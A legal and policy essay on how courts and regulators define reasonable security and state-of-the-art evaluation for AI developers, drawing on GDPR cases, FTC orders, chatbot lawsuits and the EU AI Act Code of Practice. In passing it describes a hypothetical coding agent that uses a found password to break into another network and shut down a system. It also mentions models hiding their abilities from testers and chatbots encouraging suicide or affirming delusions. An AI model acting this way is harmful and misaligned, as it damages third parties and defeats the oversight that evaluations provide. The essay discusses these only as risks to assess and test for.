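Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to take security measures "appropriate to the risk". They must consider the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purposes of what they do with the data, and how likely and serious any harm to people would be. The article lists a few measures, such as encryption and regular testing, but requires them only "as appropriate". An organisation can use an approved code of conduct or certificate as evidence of compliance, but neither is conclusive proof.

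The Court of Justice explained how to apply this in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21). In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the national tax agency and that the personal data of more than six million people had appeared online. Hundreds of them sued. One asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, for the fear that somebody might misuse the data. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because the claimant had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

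In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not prove, on its own, that the security measures were inappropriate. The regulation requires organisations to manage risk and lets them show that their measures were suitable, which would make no sense if every breach proved the opposite. But the court also held that an organisation sued for compensation must prove that its security was appropriate, so the claimant in Sofia should not have lost for lack of evidence about the tax agency's internal computer systems.

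National judges have to examine the measures themselves. They first identify the risks of the particular processing and then decide whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. An organisation cannot simply describe what it intended to do. A judge also cannot leave the decision to a court-appointed expert, because an expert report is not always necessary and may not be sufficient. The court added that an organisation does not escape liability merely because criminals caused the damage, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation.

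The rule on proof is the most useful part for AI. Like the British mine owner who had to show that a precaution was not reasonably practicable, the organisation loses if it cannot explain its choice. But this rule applies to claims for compensation. Nine days earlier, in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), the same court had held that an authority may fine a company under the GDPR only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

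The British Airways fine of October 2020 shows how a regulator can derive particular measures from a duty to take "appropriate" ones. In June 2018 an attacker logged in to the airline's network with the credentials of a cargo contractor's employee, whose account did not have multi-factor authentication. The attacker got out of the restricted area meant for contractors, found an administrator's password stored in plain text, and eventually altered the airline's website so that it copied customers' card details to another site. The attack affected about 430,000 people, and British Airways learned of it from an outsider more than two months after it began.

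Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which still applied the EU regulation at the time, followed the attacker's route and asked at each stage what British Airways could have done. It did not treat the theft itself as proof of bad security. The regulator found that the airline should have limited each user to the applications and data the job required, tested its systems with simulated attacks, and protected staff and contractor accounts with multi-factor authentication. None of this would have been excessively expensive or technically difficult, and some of the tools came with the operating system the airline already used. The fine was £20 million, down from the £183 million the regulator had proposed a year earlier.

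An authority can apply Article 32 to a new technology on the day it appears, without writing anything first, but the explanation of what the article requires comes later. British Airways waited two years for its fine. The Bulgarian claimant waited more than four years for a ruling on the questions of law, after which the case went back to Bulgaria. Until there is a decision, companies can find out what is appropriate only by paying for advice, and careless ones can instead hope that nobody attacks them. Authorities in different countries may also disagree about what is appropriate.

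### What a regulator has to decide

| | Negotiated document | Case by case | General duty reviewed by courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the detail | Experts from governments, industry and campaign groups, then a vote of member states | FTC staff, then a settlement or a judge | The company first, then an authority or court |
| Example | 65 to 150 mg of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre for large existing hard coal plants | Wyndham: 619,000 customers' cards, $10.6 million in fraud | British Airways: 430,000 people, £20 million fine |
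| Speed | Almost ten years from first meeting to last deadline | Over seven years from Wyndham's first breach to its settlement | The duty applies at once; over two years from attack to fine |
| Typical failure | The document is late or too comfortable for industry | Too few cases to reach most companies | Companies learn what was appropriate after the harm |

These methods suggest that a regulator can combine a list of measures with a general principle. The newer FTC orders contain both, so a company cannot comply by buying encryption and ignoring everything else, and the FTC does not have to prove that reasonable security requires encryption when it is missing. The Seville documents instead set the result and let companies choose how to achieve it. That approach would be attractive for AI if anyone could measure the result. Regulators can measure a coal plant's emissions in milligrams,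 but there is no comparable unit for the damage a coding agent might do. The nearest equivalent is a maximum failure rate on a named test, and developers could train their models to pass that test without making them much safer elsewhere.

Publicity involves a similar compromise. The Seville conclusions are public, but the experts may need commercially sensitive figures to write them. Under the amended directive, companies can share such figures with the Commission and with officials who have signed confidentiality agreements. Everybody else normally gets an anonymised version. Industry associations and environmental groups may see figures from named plants only if anonymous ones would make the exchange ineffective, and they must also sign confidentiality agreements. An AI regulator could likewise publish what a test must measure and how developers must report the results, while keeping the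 exact test questions and any dangerous findings confidential. It should not keep the requirement itself secret. Wyndham lost its argument about notice partly because the FTC had published its guidebook and complaints.

Eight years between reviews is far too long for AI, where a useful test may be only months old. An annual review would be more realistic, with a faster procedure for a serious incident, although developers may then have to change their tests before they have learned much from the old ones. Orders against individual companies also become outdated. The order issued to Wyndham in 2015 lasts until 2035, which is a good reason both to put specific safeguards in an order and to let the regulator amend them. The FTC has tried to keep its general advice current with short summaries of recent orders. Inside Privacy's *FTC Publishes Blog Post on Data Security Practices for Complex Systems*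 describes one summary, in which the FTC picked out three practices, including multi-factor authentication, and warned that it expected more than these.

Industry influence is harder to limit, because a regulator needs the companies' experts as much as a standards committee does. The Seville process starts from plants' measured performance, gives campaign groups a seat, records objections and leaves the final decision to public officials. These safeguards help, but they work less well when companies supply most of the experts as well as the data. An AI regulator would have an even smaller pool of experts and would probably need to run some tests itself and pay independent researchers to take part. Case-by-case enforcement keeps companies out of the drafting until settlement talks begin, but those talks are private. Public comments on the proposed settlement, like EPIC's on Illuminate, are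 a modest check.

### Which method suits the practice case

A Seville-style document would come too late for the practice case. The outside evaluation would arguably count as an available technique, since two companies already buy it, though the others would dispute whether $20 million is economically viable. The newer test would probably count as emerging. Even if experts had begun work on the day the agent was released, the document would not have bound it until eight years later, assuming they took the four years the directive allows and existing products then received four more. By then the developer would almost certainly have withdrawn the agent.

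The FTC could act sooner, and under the reasoning in *Wyndham* the developer could not object that no rule mentioned outside evaluations. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, which is harder if the damaged servers belong to a large company. The cost-benefit test would also count against it, because on the original figures the evaluation cost more than the expected loss it removed. The FTC would have a stronger case if it focused on omissions that were cheaper to fix, as the British regulator did with the airline. One example is an agent that could delete files on other people's machines without anyone's approval.

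A general duty like Article 32, with the burden of proof on the developer, fits the case best. (Article 32 itself protects only personal data, and its duties fall mainly on whoever holds the data, here probably the owner of the servers.) There are only five developers, so a regulator could examine each one's reasons in some detail, which a data protection authority cannot do for every business in its country. The developer also knows facts that the stranger does not and that affect whether the outside evaluation was worth buying, such as how thorough its in-house tests were and what they found. Under the rule in C-340/21, the damage to the servers would not by itself prove that the developer had done too little, and the developer could still rely on the $20 million price. But it would have to show what it did instead of the evaluation and produce the estimate behind the 2% risk, and it would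 lose on that point if it had no estimate.

The duty would work better if the regulator also published a short list of minimum precautions for coding agents and revised it every year. Developers would know from the list what to do before release, and the general duty would cover dangers the list didn't address. The regulator could add the newer test as soon as it had checked that the test worked on large models, even if no company had adopted it. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models in the EU, could use much the same combination.

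*LabMD* suggests that if the regulator found a breach, its order should be specific. An order to "evaluate agents adequately before release" would likely lead to the argument between two experts that the American judges described. An enforceable order would state which releases need an outside evaluation, what access the evaluators must have, which kinds of damage they must test for, and who in the company must read the results before the agent goes on sale.

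## How a breach is proved in court

A claimant who can say what reasonable care required must still prove that the developer did not take it. The best evidence is usually in documents that only the developer holds, and the claimant needs experts to explain them. Most AI cases have settled or are still at an early stage, and courts have decided only a few on the evidence. In one of these, a Canadian airline lost after offering no evidence about its chatbot. In another, an American radio host lost his claim after offering no evidence about what a careful developer would have done.

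### Duty, and whether software is a product

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, the judge found that the developer owed its users a duty of care because releasing the chatbot app created a foreseeable risk of harm.

The duty is harder to establish when a user hurts a stranger. American law generally does not require anyone to prevent another person's crimes or warn about them unless there is a special relationship. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company's logs may contain similar threats, but the company would have to find them among hundreds of millions of conversations.

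Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and better security. The owner has no remedy in tort law. He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud, if a human did it. He rejects a general duty to prevent financial loss from fraud, because it could make a programming teacher liable for a student's later frauds.

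Strict liability claims also require a product, and American courts have usually not treated software as one. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The *Garcia* judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, but not so far as they concerned the ideas in its conversations.

Claimants protect themselves by pleading both strict liability and negligence. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the people suing OpenAI, alleges defective design and failure to warn on both grounds. It also alleges "negligent undertaking", the claim that a company took on a protective task and did it carelessly. Hurwitz and Lu note that before courts treat a company's safety programme as such an undertaking, they usually want proof that someone relied on the programme or that it increased the risk.

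### Expert evidence

In federal court, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. The test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1993. Two boys had been born with serious birth defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. More than 30 published studies had found no link. Eight experts for the families disagreed, relying on animal studies, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because other scientists did not generally accept such methods.

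The Supreme Court held that general acceptance is only one consideration. A judge should also ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, and whether it has standards for its use. An appeals court then applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again. In 1999 the Supreme Court extended the test to engineers and other technical experts. California's state courts, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, have their own rules. Judges there exclude speculative opinions and still ask whether a new scientific technique is generally accepted.

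An expert on language models may struggle to show a court that their test results are reliable. Few safety tests have a known error rate, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The expert also needs to test the version of the model that caused the harm, which the developer may have withdrawn.

A written standard can support an expert's opinion, but only if the expert applies it to the facts. Hurwitz and Lu cite a case in which a judge excluded an opinion on product warnings because the expert had mentioned a safety standard without using it. Failing to cite any standard usually affects only how much weight the opinion carries. Where no standard fits exactly, some courts let experts use an equivalent one if they explain why. AI experts will probably have to do this often, for example by borrowing standards from cybersecurity.

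An expert's personal opinion is not enough to prove a breach. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a guest who slipped in a hotel bathtub lost because the expert could say only that he personally thought the standard for bathtubs should be stricter. An expert who merely believes that developers should buy outside evaluations would face the same objection.

Claimants may also struggle to find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent testing organisations and largely staff them. They may still own shares in those companies or have friends there, and their organisations need the companies' permission to test new models.

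### Internal documents

American claimants can demand relevant documents from the other side before trial. Hurwitz and Lu expect a developer's own written procedures to be the most concrete standard a court sees while outside standards for AI remain limited. These procedures do not set the legal standard, but ignoring them can be evidence of carelessness. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a Massachusetts prosecution, a company's lorry reversed over a police officer. The lorry lacked the working alarm that the company's safety policy required. The court accepted the policy as evidence of negligence because it addressed exactly that danger.

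Claimants will also want to point to safeguards that the developer added after the accident. Federal courts do not admit these safeguards as proof of negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to add them. Courts can admit them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the developer disputes that. This distinction will often matter for models that developers update every few weeks.

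Conversation logs are often the most important evidence, and courts can order companies to produce them quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered the company to keep the man's account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

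### Harm through another person's act

In most chatbot cases, a person did the final harmful act. Older American decisions generally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation. Courts now make exceptions, such as when the defendant caused the person's mental state or had a duty to prevent the suicide. A stranger's crime can also break the chain unless it was foreseeable.

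If another person was merely careless, American juries usually divide the responsibility between that person and the defendant. The EU's 2024 product liability directive is more generous to the injured person, because it requires a producer to pay in full even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. A court can still reduce the award for the injured person's own fault.

The claimant must also show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. A log showing that a user's plans changed after the model's answers is better evidence of this than a log showing only that the user talked to the model before the harm occurred. The developer will look for signs that the user had already decided what to do, or could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

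### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU directive

Many European legal systems give claimants much less access to the other side's documents than American law does. Article 9 of the 2024 directive narrows the gap. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the producer to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as millions of lines of raw logs. The producer can ask for disclosure from the claimant as well.

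Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations:

- It presumes a defect if the producer does not disclose the evidence it was ordered to, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
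- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is *likely*.

The producer can rebut each presumption. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and says that claimants may face excessive difficulty if they have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Industry groups objected during the negotiations that this comes close to reversing the burden of proof. That seems exaggerated, since the claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. But the directive does not define "likely" or "excessive", and national courts may read them differently.

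A more serious gap is that the disclosure rule covers only evidence the producer already has, so a developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose. The rules also apply only to product liability claims. The European Commission proposed similar help for people who sue over AI in negligence, but abandoned that proposal in 2025.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan would give American claimants comparable help in negligence cases. He argues that if a model has clearly malfunctioned, the claimant should be able to put the question of breach to the jury without expert or other evidence of what the developer did wrong. The jury could then find for the claimant but would not have to.

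Many states already allow this in product liability cases. It resembles a much older negligence rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. The classic example is a barrel of flour that falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as conduct that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, or as a violation of a clear safety expectation of the user or third parties. A model that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions. His main reason for this approach is that people with good claims may not sue if they cannot find an expert.

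The obvious objection is that models misbehave even when developers are careful. A falling barrel suggests carelessness because warehouse workers know how to secure barrels, but nobody knows how to make a language model reliably safe. If jurors treat every serious failure as negligence, the result is close to the strict liability that Ramakrishnan opposes. The doctrine also fits poorly when a user has worked hard to bypass the safeguards, because the failure is weaker evidence that the developer was careless.

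His proposal is still reasonable for extreme behaviour, since the developer, which has the evidence, can still explain what it did. Courts could limit the doctrine to failures that competent developers can usually prevent, though they might need an expert to identify those failures.

### Cases that courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claim before a tribunal in British Columbia. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, although another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. The airline had failed to make sure that the chatbot's answers were accurate. Moffatt supplied a screenshot of the answer. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its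 own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission", and gave no information about how the chatbot worked.

The tribunal held that a company must take reasonable care to keep the information on its website accurate, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. It applied this standard without using a technical benchmark, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned the company that used the chatbot rather than its developer.

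In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. The judge also found no proof of negligence. OpenAI had evidence that it had worked to reduce false answers and had warned users about them, while Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done differently. The judge said that inferring fault from the false answer alone would amount to strict liability, which is essentially the objection to Ramakrishnan's doctrine.

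*Benavides v. Tesla*, which reached a jury, arose from a crash in Florida in April 2019. A driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The claimants argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers better and prevented them from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. They could cite as a benchmark a 2017 recommendation by federal crash investigators for such a restriction. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot was on the accelerator, and said that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

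In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, and in February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not establish which missing precaution persuaded the jurors. But it suggests that jurors may hold a developer responsible even when a user behaved badly.

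### A ruling and then a settlement in *Garcia*

Setzer's mother alleged that the app had no proper age checks, no adequate way to report problems and no way for users to exclude indecent content. She offered no technical standard for chatbots, but based one claim on a Florida law against the sexual solicitation of children. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

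At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the order did not decide whether the company had been careless. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. Hurwitz and Lu warn that early settlements like this one delay the appeal decisions that would clarify the law, though companies may still change their practices to avoid being sued.

### Allegations against OpenAI

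In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm and that the company should have tested the model for longer before release. Their main benchmark is OpenAI's own capabilities. They say its systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages and ChatGPT could already refuse requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam broke its terms of use and ChatGPT's responses directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

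A California court coordinated the Raine case with eleven others in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and it was still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product. The family in that article alleges that ChatGPT did not end a 15-year-old's conversations about suicide or alert emergency services.

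Some claimants use statutes as the standard of care. Four of the eight cases in the motion for coordination included claims of negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In a later suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by planning how she should reduce her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The New York chiropractor case suggests that a missing licence would not by itself prove carelessness.

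Another group of cases concerns violence against other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of the resulting suits, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The judge found that a parallel state case would not resolve all the claims. This procedural ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had taken enough care.

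The Florida State University case tests an AI developer's duty to strangers. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has answered that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a separate suit in August 2026. The arguments reported so far concern duty and free speech, not a benchmark for OpenAI's safeguards.

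State governments have chosen an easier benchmark. In a deception case, the state can compare what the company said with what it did, without first proving what a reasonable developer would have done. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite insufficient testing, safeguards that users can easily get round, and an unfulfilled pledge to use more computing power for safety research. Iowa also makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

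### What a developer's file should contain

A developer can prepare for such cases by keeping a dated file for each release. It should contain at least:

- the dangers the developer considered, with its estimate of each risk and the evidence behind it
- the research it had read and the practices of other developers it knew about
- the tests it ran, on which version of the model, with all the results
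- the tests and safeguards it rejected, with the cost and the reason for each
- any written standards it followed, and where it departed from them
- the name of whoever approved the release, what that person had read, and any objections from staff
- its plan for monitoring the model and withdrawing it if necessary.

A file like this can fail even if every document in it is accurate. The developer may have tested an earlier version that lacked some of the released version's tools. Its risk process may have missed the relevant danger, as in Hurwitz and Lu's example of a companion app for young people whose developer ignored the risk of self-harm. A file written after the accident or contradicted by the staff's emails will persuade few jurors.

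Missing data can hurt a company's defense more than unfavorable data. In the Tesla case, the company told the claimants that it did not have key data from the crash. The claimants' expert then recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash.

Lawyers may advise a developer to run its risk assessment through them to keep it confidential. But a company generally cannot keep an assessment secret and also rely on it to prove care. Written records of the assessment can also help claimants, because they show what the developer knew. A developer that records a serious risk and releases the model anyway should therefore also record why it considered the release justified. A developer with no records would have little evidence to counter the claimant's expert.

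### Evidence in the practice case

The practice case is simpler than the chatbot cases in one respect, because the developer's own agent damaged the servers. The developer might still blame the user who instructed the agent. In an American negligence case, the two sides would need the following evidence.

| Issue | The stranger | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Server logs and backups that identify the agent and the damage | The agent's own logs, including the user's instructions and any warnings the user ignored |
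| Knowledge | The paper on the newer test, incident reports, staff emails | A dated record of what staff had read and how they responded |
| Other developers' practice | Evidence that two rivals buy outside evaluations, and why | Evidence that the other two rely on serious in-house tests |
| Cost and risk | An expert who puts the risk above 2%, and evidence that earlier booking would have cut the cost | The calculations behind the $20 million and the 2%, made before release |
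| Causation | A test of the same version in which an outside evaluator finds the fault | An expert who explains why the evaluation would probably have missed it |

The causation evidence may be the hardest for the stranger to get. On the figures in the case, the evaluation would have removed three-quarters of the risk, which suggests it would probably have prevented this loss. But the stranger needs an expert to defend that figure and access to the released version of the agent to test the estimate. The stranger should therefore write to the developer immediately and ask it to preserve that version and its logs.

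Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, the stranger could get the case to a jury without expert testimony on breach, since a person who deliberately wrecked someone else's servers would commit a crime. The developer would then need to use its file to show that it had been careful. In the EU, if the directive covered the loss, the stranger could argue that destroying a third party's data is an obvious malfunction and could ask for the developer's in-house test results. If the developer defied a court order to disclose them, the court would presume that the agent was defective.

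## What "state of the art" requires of frontier models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, but it does not define the phrase. The voluntary Code of Practice defines it as a level above whatever providers accept among themselves, so a company cannot meet it just by copying its competitors. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. By early December it had questioned more than 30 providers but had not opened a formal case, so no company has yet had to defend its reading of the phrase in court.

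### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Code's safety chapter is meant for only about 5 to 15 companies, its drafters say on artificialintelligenceact.eu, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

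The provider of such a model has four duties:

1. It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
2. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
3. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
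4. It must give the model and the hardware it runs on an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Only the first duty mentions the state of the art. The second is the broadest, but it covers only *systemic* risks. These come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely, and significantly affect the EU market, for example by endangering public health or security. A model that miscalculates one customer's taxes does not create such a risk, even if its developer was careless.

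New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What signing the Code changes

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that spell out these duties. It also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025 (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Commission did not have to, because independent experts finished the Code on 10 July and the Commission judged it adequate on 1 August.

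The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard would. Until such a standard exists, Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A provider that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warned that the provider might receive more requests for information. The Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. When it sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code.

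OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code still matters to companies that rejected it. The AI Office's first information requests show that it expects providers to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers.)

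The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act or obstructing supervision, so breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. A signatory that skips a measure can therefore argue that it met Article 55 in some other way, although this is hard to argue after promising to take the measure.

### Best practice and state of the art

The safety chapter's glossary defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at the time. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

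Best practice in this sense resembles the lowest of the three German levels, except that only the regulated companies' opinion counts. Industry custom can therefore help a provider prove that it followed best practice, but cannot prove that it met the state of the art. If all five developers in the practice case considered one test the best, that test would be best practice, and the state of the art would be more advanced.

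Read literally, the definition makes an excellent test inadequate once every provider adopts it. The test becomes best practice, and since the state of the art "goes beyond" best practice, using the test is no longer enough, even if nobody has a better one. The AI Office would do better to read the definition as requiring the best method that experts have validated, whether or not providers already accept it.

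The chapter uses a third term, "appropriate", to mean suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A provider can choose an appropriate measure from best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, though none of the chapter's measures requires best practice by name. Under the chapter's introduction, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless the provider can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. A signatory that relies on best practice should therefore be able to explain why that was enough, and Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of its reasons.

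### The measures that demand the state of the art

| Part of the chapter | What must be state of the art | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | The safety framework | Write down how it assesses and limits risks, review this at least once a year and after incidents that cast doubt on it, and record every change |
| Measure 3.2 | Model evaluations | Test what the model can do and tends to do, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour |
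| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation (getting the model to show its full abilities) | Match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, give it the tools it will have in use, and reduce the chance that it hides what it can do |
| Appendix 3.3 | Tests of safeguards | Check whether the safeguards work, including when someone attacks them |
| Measure 3.3 | Risk modelling | Set out the paths by which the model could cause harm |
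| Measure 3.4 | Risk estimation | Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words |
| Appendix 2.2 | Benchmarks used to claim an exemption | Show that the model scores no higher than one the provider has already found safe enough |

Risk modelling is the least familiar of these. For a coding agent, the provider might describe a scenario in which a user asks for a routine repair and the agent finds a password in a file, uses it to enter another company's network, and shuts down a system there. The provider then designs tests for the steps that matter most, since testing whether the agent writes correct code would reveal little about this danger.

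Appendix 3 also sets conditions for the tests. The results must be accurate, predict how the model behaves outside the test, and be reproducible by other researchers. Testers need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They also need enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, far more than the week that OpenAI allegedly allowed in the Raine case.

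Under Appendix 3.5, independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. The chapter allows only two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the provider has already cleared. The second is for a provider that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint a qualified evaluator. That provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and generally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

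The provider reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If no outsider took part, the provider must explain which exception applied.

The measures for *reducing* risk are worded more loosely. The provider's safeguards (such as filters, refusals and staged access), security measures and monitoring after release must be "appropriate", although an appendix lists many of the security measures, such as multi-factor authentication and isolated test environments. A signatory therefore commits to a stricter standard for measuring risk than for reducing it. Article 55 likewise mentions the state of the art only for evaluations.

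Much of the Code was already company policy. The Oxford study *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared an earlier draft of the Code with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. A large developer would therefore find it hard to argue that the measures are impractical, but the study does not show that companies carry them out at the level the Code now requires.

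### Who decides where the forefront is

The Code does not explain how to identify the forefront of research. Eder and colleagues proposed an answer in an April 2026 memo, a joint project of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a non-profit. The memo has no official status, though one of its 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, had been a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the safety chapter.

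Their argument starts from the word "beyond". Best practice depends on what providers accept, so if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, providers' acceptance cannot be the test for it. They argue that the wider community of experts has to validate the methods instead, including academics, civil society groups and independent evaluators as well as companies. Anyone can advance the state of the art if other experts can check the claim, for example through peer review or by reproducing the result.

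A method then has to meet three criteria:

- **Availability.** Providers can actually adopt it. The inventor need not publish every detail if disclosure would be dangerous or would make the method less effective.
- **Proportionality.** It strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden. Where a risk is high or uncertain, a more expensive method can still qualify.
- **Verifiability.** People other than the providers can examine it, which requires clear documentation and, for tests, reproducible results.

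The memo also describes how the level would change over time. The AI Office and others would monitor for gaps, such as a new danger that no current test detects. Researchers and companies would develop methods to fill those gaps and send their evidence to the AI Office through secure channels. The AI Office would then assess each method against the three criteria, with help from its panel of scientific advisers in difficult cases, and announce the result. A public register would list the current state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details.

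This reading of the Code is better than one that lets providers decide, because the glossary already has a term for what providers accept. It also prevents an industry from choosing its own standard, as the German water industry largely did. But Ramakrishnan described ties between testing organisations and developers, so the experts are less separate from the companies than the memo's argument requires.

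The second criterion makes cost part of the definition, as EU law does for best available techniques in industry. German courts treat cost as a separate question. The memo's approach suits Article 55, which gives providers no separate step for objecting that a state-of-the-art evaluation is too expensive. The drawback is that any dispute about a method can become one about its cost, which the provider usually knows most about.

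### The practice case under the Code

If the developer's coding agent runs on the developer's own model, and that model is in the systemic-risk class, the safety chapter covers the model but not the agent built on it. The provider must still consider the software into which it can reasonably expect people to integrate the model.

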